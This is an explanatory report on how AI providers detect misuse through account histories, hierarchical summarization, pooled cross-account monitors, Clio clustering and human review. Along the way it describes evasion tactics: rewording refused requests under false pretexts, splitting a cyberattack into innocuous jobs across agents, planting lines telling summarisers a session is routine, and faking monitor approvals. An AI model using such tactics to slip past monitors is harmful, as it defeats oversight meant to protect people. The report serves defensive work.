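The clearest sign of misuse is a near-copy of a request that the model has already refused. Corll's rule compares consecutive messages, but a service that keeps an account's history can compare each new message with every refused one, so it can catch a second attempt two weeks later. The service can find requests that differ only in a brand name by using edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. It can find looser copies by using embeddings, lists of numbers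 that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Repeated requests often come from software working normally. An application may resend a failed request automatically, and a recruiter's tool may send the same template with every CV. Ignoring identical requests that arrive seconds apart removes most of the automatic retries. Storing only the embeddings of refused requests does not fully protect privacy. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker can reconstruct text from embeddings.

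A more careful user rewords the request. The burglar might ask how to "service" an alarm without the code, or say the method is for a heist novel. Edit distance can't detect this kind of rewording, so a language model has to compare the requests. But plenty of people reword a request because the first response missed their meaning, or because the refusal included an invitation to explain. The changes can help distinguish these cases. A homeowner may add facts, such as when they moved in, whereas someone trying to get around the refusal may only remove the words that seemed to cause it.

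A third thing to track is how a user's intent shifts. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for rapid changes in the intent label a classifier assigns, for example from looking up information to running code. The user's explanations are also worth comparing across the account's history. Someone who asks the same question as a new homeowner on Monday, a locksmith on Wednesday and a novelist on Friday has probably lied at least twice, unless more than one person uses the account.

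Users can also return to a topic in new sessions. This helps someone probing the model, because it usually has no record of its earlier refusals, and someone splitting up a task, because no single conversation contains all the parts. Students writing dissertations also return to the same topic over many sessions. The order of events helps a little in telling misuse from ordinary use. Coming back after a helpful answer is normal, but coming back after each refusal, or asking in every session for exactly the piece that the last one left out, deserves a closer look.

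Zhang and colleagues also propose watching for accounts that repeatedly come close to their usage limit without exceeding it, a pattern they associate with slow automated probing. A company whose plan closely matches its normal usage would show the same pattern.

None of these signs is strong evidence alone. Suppose one account in 10,000 is probing for something harmful, and a given sign appears in 20% of those accounts and 1% of the others. An account that shows the sign has about a 0.2% chance of being one of the harmful ones. A second sign with the same figures would raise the chance to about 4% if the two were independent, but they rarely are, since people who reword a refused request often also retry it in a new session. The signs are therefore better for deciding whose history to read than for deciding what to do about an account.

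### How hierarchical summarization works

A heavy user of an AI agent can produce more text in a week than a reviewer could read in a year. A reviewer would also find no sign of probing in the click farm described earlier, because the model never refuses to click. Sumers and colleagues built their system at Anthropic for such cases and published the method, hierarchical summarization, in February 2025.

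In the first step, a language model condenses each interaction, meaning one prompt and the model's answer, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. With computer use, an interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. One night's summary for the click farm might record that the user asked for a click on an advertisement after clearing the browser's cookies, and that the click went through.

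In the second step, a language model writes a usage report on hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user. This is possible because the summaries are short. At 300 tokens each, 300 summaries would take up 90,000 tokens, whereas 300 original interactions of 100,000 tokens each would take up 30 million. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. For the click farm, it could describe three weeks of nightly clicks on forty companies' pages and point to a few examples.

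In the third step, the model assigns a harm level, following instructions that define several levels and give examples of harmful behaviour for each. Anthropic uses the level to decide which reports need human review, and a reviewer can follow the citations back to the original text. The model can also assign levels to single interactions, so a gravely harmful request can be flagged before it forms part of a pattern.

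The method does not save much computing, because the first model still has to read all 30 million tokens, but it leaves less for the second model and the reviewer to read. An operator could reduce the computing by summarising only accounts flagged by a monitor that needs less of it, but that monitor might never flag the click farm. Anthropic limited the computing by applying the method to one new product instead of all its traffic.

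A very busy account, with 3,000 interactions a week, would fill ten reports of 300 interactions each. A task spread thinly across them might appear once in each report and look trivial every time. An operator could add a third layer that summarises the reports, though each layer loses some detail.

The user also writes part of what the summariser reads, so a prompt could contain a line telling any later reader to describe the session as routine website testing. Sumers and colleagues withhold their exact prompt to reduce the risk of such attacks. An operator should still plant similar lines in test conversations and check the resulting summaries. Like the quoting monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested, the summariser could also copy out suspicious passages so that reviewers could check each summary against them.

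### What Anthropic checked

Staff on Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, which came from internal red-teaming and real use. They rated each summary on a four-grade scale for accuracy, meaning that it contained nothing invented, and for completeness, and counted the top two grades as sufficient. They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough.

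How much a 4% error rate matters depends on the misuse. In a report built from 300 summaries, about 12 would fall short on accuracy. That would matter little for the click farm, whose pattern appears in nearly all of them. But if a user asked one decisive question among 299 harmless ones, the summary of that question would have about a 4% chance of being inaccurate, assuming errors occur at random. They may not, because disguised requests are harder to summarise. The ratings also apply only to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so an operator using a different summariser would need to repeat the evaluation.

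Usage reports were harder to check because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They say they measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against human judgements and used the results to improve the instructions, but they did not publish the figures.

The review process was also poorly suited to finding misses, because reviewers read the report first and opened the underlying prompts only if the report seemed to show a possible violation. This is a sensible way to find false alarms, but when a report wrongly describes a harmful account as harmless, nobody opens the prompts. To estimate recall for whole accounts, reviewers would have to read the original interactions of some accounts whose reports looked clean.

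The evidence that the method finds unlisted harm is similarly thin. It caught attempts to buy explosive precursors, but one catch does not show how many other harms it missed. The worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues report from users other than known red-teamers was some limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. Either there was little serious misuse in the first months of computer use, or the system did not find it.

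Anthropic named cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as the next areas for the method in its February post. In August 2025 it wrote that it was using the method to monitor for harmful cyber use and misuse of computer use. It gave automated influence operations as an example of activity that may look like a violation only in aggregate. The August account gives no error rates either.

### Independent tests on computer-using agents

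*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides figures from outside Anthropic. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful tasks for agents that control a computer, such as switching off a firewall or adding a hidden user with administrator rights, and 52 common harmful requests, such as writing fake news. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, normally for at most 15 steps. A language model monitored the agent and counted the task as malicious if any step looked malicious.

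The latest version reports an average monitoring accuracy of 77% on the computer tasks. Every task was harmful, so this accuracy is the same as recall. The averages below cover nine agents and four monitors.

| What the monitor judged | Share of harmful tasks flagged |
|---|---|
| Common harmful requests, with the agent's reasoning | 94% |
| Computer tasks, with the instruction and the agent's reasoning | 77% |
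| Computer tasks, from the agent's actions alone | 65% |

The last row leaves out tasks that the agent refused before doing anything. The drop from 77% to 65% would make sense if a task's purpose is seldom clear from its commands. In one example, the instruction told the agent to copy pictures "stealthily" for later theft. A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning flagged the task, while a monitor that saw only the commands classified them as ordinary file management. An account summary should therefore record what the user asked for as well as what the agent did. But a careful misuser would probably leave out the word "stealthily", so 65% may be closer to what an operator can expect in such cases.

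Tian and colleagues also tried hierarchical summarization, with two monitors watching one agent. In the latest version of their paper, they report gains of up to 13%. In the first version, they reported an average accuracy of 72% and a gain from summarization of only 3.9 percentage points, or two more tasks out of 52. If the 13% is also in percentage points, it amounts to about seven tasks. With so few tasks and one run of each, neither figure is precise.

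Those gains may also come with many false alarms, because Tian and colleagues flag a whole task if a single step looks suspicious. They report no false-positive rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged 2% of harmless steps at random, it would flag 26% of harmless 15-step tasks. The researchers had already written a harmless counterpart for each of the 52 tasks to find out why agents refused the originals. An operator could measure a monitor's false-positive rate by running it on similar counterparts.

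Anthropic's 96% and CUAHarm's 77% are compatible, because a monitor can describe an event correctly and still misjudge it. One agent in the benchmark was told to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. The monitor correctly reported that the agent had run the processor at full load and then switched off the machine, but it classified this as a legitimate stress test. A staff member rating the description for accuracy and completeness might well have passed it.

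The benchmark tests summarization on single tasks, where there is little to aggregate. An account's history contains much more to aggregate, such as the same routine repeated on forty companies' pages, so summarization's advantage there could be larger than 13%. It could also be smaller if harmless work obscures the few interactions that matter. Finding out would require a test set of complete account histories, some with misuse spread across weeks of ordinary activity.

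### Judging customers by their own usual pattern

All these methods struggle with customers whose honest work looks suspicious. The GDELT Project's *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety* proposes judging each customer against its own "pattern of life", as security teams do with computers on a network. GDELT uses language models to process world news, and found that safety filters blocked articles about discrimination and minorities. The post is an opinion piece and reports no test of its proposal.

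In its example, a newsroom's summaries normally produce a 10% violation rate, and a person would investigate only if that rate suddenly rose. The same would apply to a customer-service application that normally runs at 2%. A slow rise there might mean that the company's customers are getting angrier, while a sudden jump might follow a power cut or a newly discovered attack on the chatbot. New customers would face stricter limits until they had built a reputation.

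A log-only tier already avoids GDELT's main complaint because it lets the newsroom's articles through. The baseline would mostly save reviewers' time. If the newsroom sends 1,000 articles a day, the monitor flags about 100, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours.

The drawback is that a customer who normally triggers many flags can hide more misuse. This happens, for example, if flags occur at random and the operator raises an alarm when the daily count is three standard deviations above normal.

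| Customer | Requests a day | Usual flags | Alarm above | Flags after 20 harmful requests are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service application | 1,000 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| Newsroom | 1,000 | 100 | 128 | 120 |

The same 20 harmful requests set off the alarm at the customer-service application but not at the newsroom. In practice, the newsroom's alarm threshold would have to be even higher, because flagged articles arrive in bursts when a big story breaks.

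Baselines miss misuse that stays constant. The click farm runs the same routine every night, so after a few weeks its record would make fraud look normal for that account. A customer who increases misuse slowly enough can also raise a moving baseline, as a patient user can within a conversation. Comparing a newsroom with other newsrooms, as well as with its own past, makes both kinds of misuse harder to hide. For the most dangerous categories, such as help with biological weapons, no customer should have a personal allowance.

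Checking an account's activity against its history works best when the account has been stolen. A thief who uses an accountant's login to write malware immediately changes the subject and volume of the account's requests, and probably the hours too. Anthropic's comparison of signs of abuse with typical account use suits this case. The case for strict limits on new customers is weaker, because they restrict every honest newcomer, while a determined misuser can buy or steal an account with a good record.

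Providers can vet some customers instead of waiting for their account history to establish a baseline. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this for organisations whose legitimate research overlaps with the dangerous subjects its classifiers block. The company checks an organisation's legitimacy and security, and requires an established relationship and a history of compliance with its usage policy. It can then exempt the organisation from certain classifier actions, keep monitoring its use, and switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse or activity outside the agreed scope.

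Unlike a vetted exemption, which depends on who the customer is and what work it does, a baseline depends only on the account's past activity, whether or not that activity was honest. Vetting takes staff time for every customer, so it is practical for a few hundred laboratories and newsrooms but not for millions of individuals. An automatic baseline for individuals requires analysing conversations that no monitor flagged, in order to learn what is normal for each person. An operator can limit that intrusion by storing only daily counts by topic, which would be enough to notice that requests from an accountant's login had suddenly shifted to malware.

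## Finding patterns spread over many accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

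The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents as routine requests. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and Claude carried it out without the context that would have shown its purpose. The software kept track of the whole operation and combined results from different sessions.

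Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but does not describe the monitor involved. Its staff then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. A summary of one account's history helps only if that account did enough of the work to look suspicious, so an operator has to compare accounts to find the others.

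### A test attack split among agents

Brown and colleagues built a similar attack to test monitors. A supervising model received a difficult exercise from a hacking competition, split it into parts and passed them to worker agents, describing each part as ordinary engineering. Each worker started with an empty conversation, as if it belonged to a different account.

The supervisor, an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the exercises alone but 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2 agents as workers. Splitting the task therefore let a weak model use a stronger one's skills while hiding the purpose. A more capable supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and no more with disguised help, so this kind of attack is most useful to people who lack a capable model of their own.

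The researchers first tried a standard monitor that reads one agent's conversation at a time. At modest false-positive rates, it caught almost every attack that divided the task within a single conversation, but only about 20% of the attacks that divided it among separate agents. On average, it stopped the single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access, but the multi-agent attacks could carry out essentially the whole break-in before the monitor caught them.

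### Pooling suspicion as requests arrive

To catch the divided attacks, Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that remembers suspicious requests from all accounts and updates its memory with each new one. It compares texts by their embeddings, the numbers that represent their meaning. A cluster is a group of texts whose embeddings are close together, and its centroid is roughly their average. For each new request, the monitor takes these steps:

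1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into an embedding.
3. The system finds the cluster with the most similar centroid. If even that one is not similar enough, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the request and its score, drops exact duplicates and ranks its entries from most to least suspicious.
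5. The system calls a language model in two cases: when the request is suspicious but below the level for outright refusal, or when the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold.
6. The language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow it.

Suppose five accounts each work on one part of a break-in at the same company, and the standard monitor scores their requests 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. None comes near a block threshold of 0.9. The operator has set the system to add up a cluster's five highest scores and call the language model when the total passes 1.8. After four requests the total is 1.60. The fifth raises it to 1.95, so the system sends all five requests to the language model together.

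The language model is instructed to give more weight to offensive steps that recur in several sessions than to steps repeated within a single session. It is also instructed not to refuse merely because a request mentions vulnerabilities or hacking competitions, and to ignore any instructions in the evidence.

Centroids make this fast enough for live traffic. If a million earlier conversations form 5,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 5,000 centroids instead of a million conversations. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch could require comparing about 500 billion pairs.

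Unlike the cumulative sum for a single conversation, this total does not fall when users add harmless requests, so they cannot use padding to offset earlier suspicious ones. But large clusters can pass the threshold by chance. If 1% of harmless requests score at least 0.40, a cluster of 1,000 harmless questions about network administration contains about ten such scores, and the top five alone add up to at least 2.0. For popular subjects, the system therefore has to rely mostly on the language model to distinguish misuse from harmless use.

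### How much the pooled evidence helped

The researchers mixed each of 50 divided attacks into recordings of agents doing programming and web tasks, with ten or a hundred harmless conversations for every attack conversation. They repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

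| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pooled evidence | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Pooled evidence | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled evidence, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

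With a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation, pooling caught about five more attacks out of 50 at the same false-positive rate. The looser setting shows a bigger benefit, since pooling halved the number of harmless conversations refused for the same recall. (The 55% is not comparable with the 20% in the earlier test, which used different traffic.)

Pooling also gave earlier warnings. In the looser setting, the measured delay before detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps with a standard monitor to 25.4 with pooling. The researchers count a missed attack as detected at the end, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

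For about 99% of requests, the extra delay was negligible because the system never called the language model.

Several features of the test limit what an operator can infer from it. All the verdicts came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a newer model might do better. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary software and web work, so a service with many penetration testers as customers should expect more false positives. The researchers acknowledge in their instructions to the language model that the test policy can block legitimate security work.

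### What 14,700 flags a day would mean

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 14,700 of them. Refusing those would interrupt thousands of people's work. Logging them instead avoids the interruptions, but reading each flagged conversation for five minutes would take 1,225 hours, or a day's work for 153 reviewers.

Most of that reading would be wasted. The earlier staffing example assumed that one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, about a hundredth of the rate in the harder of the two tests. Even if the monitor flagged all 100 harmful conversations in a million, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A second model could shorten the queue only if it made different mistakes from the language model that already checked these flags.

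A better approach is to review clusters instead of individual conversations. If the 14,700 flags fell into 600 clusters and a reviewer needed 15 minutes to read the most suspicious entries in each, the work would take 19 reviewers a total of 150 hours. Brown and colleagues do not report how many clusters their flags formed, so an operator would have to measure this on its own traffic.

Logging also lets the operator use evidence that arrives late. In the five-account example, a live monitor has already let four requests through by the time the fifth reveals the pattern. A reviewer can go back to those four and look up their accounts if the retention period has not expired.

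The drawback is that review can be too slow. Anthropic reports that the espionage group's agents sent several requests a second at their busiest. At two a second, 25 harmful steps take about 13 seconds, which is too little time for a person to respond. In a days-long campaign against 30 targets, review might still protect most of them, but it would do little against a single quick break-in. An operator could therefore log a cluster when its total first passes the threshold, and stop further requests only if the language model also finds a coherent attack.

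### What two months of attacks revealed

Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts through 1,159 user IDs. Unlike an outside attacker, they could see each request's suspicion score and cluster.

The method had two weaknesses. First, changes in vocabulary and file names could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. To address this, the researchers compared each request with a set of related clusters instead of just one. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms against later requests. Removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious entries reduced this problem.

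Some testers planted fake approvals and fake monitor results in their requests to mislead the language model. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. This trick can do more damage in a review of a cluster than in a summary of one account, because one planted message could affect the verdict on the whole cluster.

The monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. People who attempt jailbreaks tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged their requests more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions, while a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. Someone who opens a new account after every refusal may therefore still leave a recognisable cluster of similar requests.

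### Clio and the grouping of whole populations

Anthropic had been grouping conversations by meaning since 2024, though in batches rather than live. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for learning how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations.

Clio uses a language model to summarise what each conversation asks for, leaving out private details. It converts the summaries to embeddings and groups them with k-means. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps. A language model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters from broad subjects to narrow ones.

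In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio identified the correct broad category for 94%. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so processing a million a day would cost about $490 a day at the same rate.

Researchers using Clio see only the descriptions. The system discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that reveals private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size.

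These protections also make misuse harder to detect. Someone running a fraud through a dozen accounts might produce a cluster small enough for Clio to discard. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The term "privacy-preserving" fits Clio's research use much better than its use against abuse.

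Tamkin and colleagues describe three groups of accounts that Anthropic removed after Clio drew attention to them:

- **Search-engine spam:** many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually.
- **Sexual role-play:** many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure. Anthropic removed them because they were coordinated, since it does not generally ban an account for a single violation of this kind.
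- **Reselling:** several accounts were selling unauthorised access to Claude.

Several of these used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically for being in a cluster, because harmless users could be in it too.

Clustering conversations can also help operators find another monitor's errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged its conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An operator with thousands of similar false flags can find their cause this way without judging each one.

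Clio is poor at finding rare events. A single request for help with a weapon does not form a cluster, however serious it is, so Clio cannot replace monitors that score individual messages. Finding no suspicious cluster also does not rule out coordinated misuse.

### What Anthropic has built since

Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. When such a study reveals violations of the company's rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated findings to its safety staff.

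Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists several ways researchers can misread a cluster. Small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one topic over several clusters, and a single cluster can combine several small topics. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, but the system puts each conversation in only one cluster.

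A cluster's label can also sound more serious than its typical conversation, because the instructions for writing labels slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. When Anthropic checked, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. A reviewer should therefore read some of the conversations before accepting a label such as "malware development", and should not treat the size of the cluster as a count of offenders.

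Anthropic also uses evidence other than text to find networks of fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns to collect Claude's answers and train competing models on them, a practice called distillation. The companies behind these campaigns usually bought access from proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find these accounts, then tries to attribute them to one organisation instead of banning them individually.

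Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost 3 million exchanges a day. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which a busy coding agent might plausibly reach. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an earlier proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in other traffic.

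These networks also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. A model provider may therefore need records from several platforms to see the whole network.

### Linking accounts and its limits

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that shared evidence helps little when a service cannot link the accounts involved. They suggest making identity more reliable or new identities more expensive. Anthropic already does some of this. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic's systems can require the owner to verify their identity, and the company bans accounts that fail.

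Where links do exist, none of the common ones proves that two accounts have the same owner.

| What the accounts share | Why one attacker's accounts might share it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of prompts | One program writes them all | A popular tool, a course exercise or a prompt copied from a forum |
| Network address | One computer or proxy sends them all | A university, an office or a VPN |
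| Payment card | One person pays | A company pays for its staff |
| Opening date | Someone opened them in bulk | A class began or a product launched |
| A named target | The accounts are working on one break-in | Defenders are responding to the same published vulnerability |

Even a signal that rarely matches by chance can produce many false links, because there are so many pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a signal that matches by chance in only one unrelated pair in a million produces about 500,000 false links.

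False matches cause more trouble when an operator follows chains of links. If account A matches B and B matches C, the operator might put all three in one group. At two chance matches per million pairs, each account would have two false links on average. If those links were spread randomly, about 80% of the service's accounts would end up in a single group. Real coincidences are not spread randomly, and those from a university's shared address would be concentrated among its students. But the calculation shows why software should not merge groups automatically on one weak signal.

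Requiring two signals to match before linking accounts reduces false links if the signals are independent. If each signal matches in one unrelated pair in 10,000, both will match in one pair in 100 million, which leaves about 5,000 false links among a million accounts. But two colleagues may share both an office network and a company card because they have the same employer, so those two matches should count as little more than one.

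### When unrelated users look like one group

Thirty students on a security course might each ask an AI agent for help with the same practice break-in. The pooled monitor would group their similar, moderately suspicious requests from thirty accounts into one cluster. Its language model is instructed to treat repetition across sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, so it could wrongly label the cluster a misuse campaign.

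Sun and colleagues attribute the error to a mismatch between the requests a service can link and the requests whose answers reach the same person. One attacker may control several groups of requests that the service cannot connect, which lets the attack through. A group that looks like one user may also contain several unrelated people, whose harmless requests can look like misuse when combined.

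If an operator requires requests to be very similar before they join a cluster, an attack that uses varied vocabulary gets split across clusters. Loosening the requirement groups the students with the attackers, so adjusting it cannot reduce both errors on its own. Brown and colleagues check several neighbouring clusters to find split attacks, but this also brings in more requests from unrelated people.

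Distinctive wording shared across accounts can be misleading evidence of coordination, because many unrelated people can use the same tool. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London examined the cluster descriptions from the outside studies of Claude and could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, probably because the description included phrases from the tool. A monitor that treated those phrases as a sign of coordination would put everyone using the tool under suspicion.

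Shared infrastructure can mislead in the same way. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so traffic through the same proxy network did not all come from one company. Proxy services also use stolen keys, in which case the account belongs to a victim whose legitimate requests may appear in the log alongside the thief's.

Checking how the requests fit together can help a reviewer tell these cases apart. The students each ask for every step of the same exercise. In a divided attack, the accounts ask for different steps, and one may use a detail, such as the name of an internal server, that appeared only in an answer to another account. This test would not work for the spam network, whose accounts all asked for much the same thing. The reviewer would have to rely on payment records, account opening dates and timing instead.

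The operator should keep a group's flag separate from its members' records. If the monitor added a flag to all thirty students' histories, each student would look like a repeat offender the next time they asked about security. The operator can instead store one entry for the group, listing the accounts, the features that linked them and the version of the clustering software. It can then add a finding to an account's record only after a reviewer has confirmed that the account took part.

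## Reviewing the flagged cases

Most entries in a review queue are harmless, so a reviewer has to find out what the user was doing and leave a decision that someone else can check. The workflow that Sumers and colleagues describe for computer use supplies the middle of the procedure: after a worrying usage report, reviewers read the prompts it cites and a random sample of prompts. A complete procedure adds some sorting before these steps and a written decision after them:

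1. Merge duplicates into one entry, and set aside the operator's own tests and known red-teamers. Keep the number of copies, because forty attempts at one question are evidence in themselves.
2. Rank the remaining cases by severity and time pressure as well as score.
3. Read the summary of the conversation or account.
4. Check the messages it cites, along with the model's answers.
5. Read a random sample of the account's other messages.
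6. Look for innocent explanations, and check what else each one would predict.
7. Record the decision and the reason for it.

Setting aside the operator's own testing first can remove most of the queue. When Anthropic searched the traffic from its feedback platforms, 95% of the transcripts rated high risk came from its own teams and red-teaming exercises. The operator should identify testers by their accounts rather than by the subject of their messages, and should still read a few of their conversations, since a tester's account would be a good place to hide misuse.

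The operator can again rank the cases by expected saving, pdH, and allow for urgency by calculating how much of that saving a day's delay would lose. Suppose a spam account is 60% likely to be harmful, the harm is 200, and review can prevent 90% of it today or 85% tomorrow. Waiting a day reduces the expected saving by 6. A suspected break-in may be only 10% likely, but if the harm is 50,000 and review can prevent 50% of it today or 10% tomorrow, the same delay reduces the expected saving by 2,000.

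The random sample guards against a misleading summary. The model that wrote the summary also chose the citations, so they will usually support it even if the account's other messages do not. If a summary correctly describes 60% of an account's messages as phishing, ten messages drawn at random should include about six phishing messages, and the chance of drawing none is about one in 10,000. The sample is much worse at finding rare events. If only three of an account's 300 messages matter, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

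### Three weeks of chemistry questions

Suppose an account has sent 120 messages in three weeks, 35 of them about chemistry. In the first week the user asked why certain substances are poisonous. In the second they asked in general terms how chemists make and purify such substances, and the model refused one request for a procedure. In the third they asked about buying laboratory supplies as a private person. The monitor flagged six messages. According to the summary, the user is moving from theory to making a poison and wants to avoid controls on purchases.

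Two of the six flags are automatic resends, which leaves four. The account does not belong to a tester. The possible harm is severe and the last message arrived yesterday, so reviewers look at this case before spam accounts with much higher scores.

The summary cites all four flagged messages, and three of them match its description. In the fourth, the user only asked whether shops sell goggles and glassware to people without a university account, and did not mention avoiding controls. The reviewer notes the error, but the user's messages do shift from theory to practice.

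The reviewer then reads 12 of the other messages, chosen at random. Five are chemistry exam problems unrelated to poisons, two are drafts of a laboratory report, and the rest are about travel and cooking. The user now seems likely to be taking a chemistry course, which the reviewer could not have learned from the cited messages alone. But someone taking a course could also intend harm, so the reviewer looks for details that would distinguish coursework from a harmful aim.

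| What the reviewer checks | Points towards a course | Points towards a harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| Range of topics | The questions cover a syllabus, including its dull parts | They narrow to one dangerous substance |
| Kind of help wanted | Explanations and corrections | Working instructions |
| Reaction to the refusal | The user moves on or asks why the subject is restricted | The user asks for the same missing piece in new words |
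| Practical concerns | Safety rules, marks and deadlines | Quantities, secrecy or access to a particular person |
| Consistency | Topics and dates fit a school term | The user is a student one day and a factory manager the next |

After the refusal, this user asked why the model would not explain and then returned to an exam problem. That is consistent with someone taking a course, but it doesn't explain the question about private purchases.

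The weight an alarming question deserves depends on how many innocent users ask the same thing. Suppose one in 2,000 of the chemistry accounts that reach this stage has a harmful aim. If a quarter of the harmful users ask about private purchases, and one in 200 innocent students also does, the question multiplies the odds of a harmful aim by 50 and raises the probability to about 2.4%. Reviewers will rarely know these rates, but guessing at them helps avoid treating the question as near proof.

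### When to keep watching

The reviewer decides to keep watching for two weeks. This is reasonable because the next few messages will probably show which explanation is right, and general answers will do little harm in the meantime. The service's separate monitor, which blocks dangerous procedures, also stays on. Waiting would be wrong if one more answer could complete the user's plan.

A decision to keep watching a user needs an end date and a list of events that would end the watch sooner. The reviewer writes, "The user is probably taking a course, since they asked about exam problems from across the syllabus and moved on after a refusal. The private purchase of supplies is unexplained. Review in 14 days, or at once if the user asks for a procedure again or mentions a target." A colleague who takes over the case can act on this note without repeating the work.

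On the ninth day the user pastes in an assignment and asks for help with its safety section. The assignment is from a distance-learning course that includes simple experiments at home, which explains the glassware. If half of such students but only a tenth of harmful users would produce such a document, seeing it divides the odds that the user is harmful by five and lowers the probability to about 0.5%. An assignment is easy to fake, so the reviewer gives more weight to how well it fits three weeks of exam problems. The reviewer closes the case as harmless and records why.

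If the user had instead asked for the refused procedure in code words, or asked how to give something to a named person unnoticed, the reviewer would have passed the case to a specialist that day. If nothing relevant had happened in the two weeks, the reviewer should also have closed the case. Renewing the watch because nothing had proved the user innocent would keep a probable student under inspection indefinitely.

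### Why reviewers disagree

Two careful people could reach different decisions on the ninth day. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement on prompts that a set of classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, much like the ambiguous texts that collect in a log-only tier. Annotators described what the user wanted and graded each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, agreement on harmful versus safe had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. If each person had called half the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on about 78% of them.

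The new labels also matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among prompts written to deceive. When people disagreed on the four-point scale, they mostly differed by one grade. An operator who records such grades can therefore tell small disagreements from large ones, which isn't possible with yes-or-no labels.

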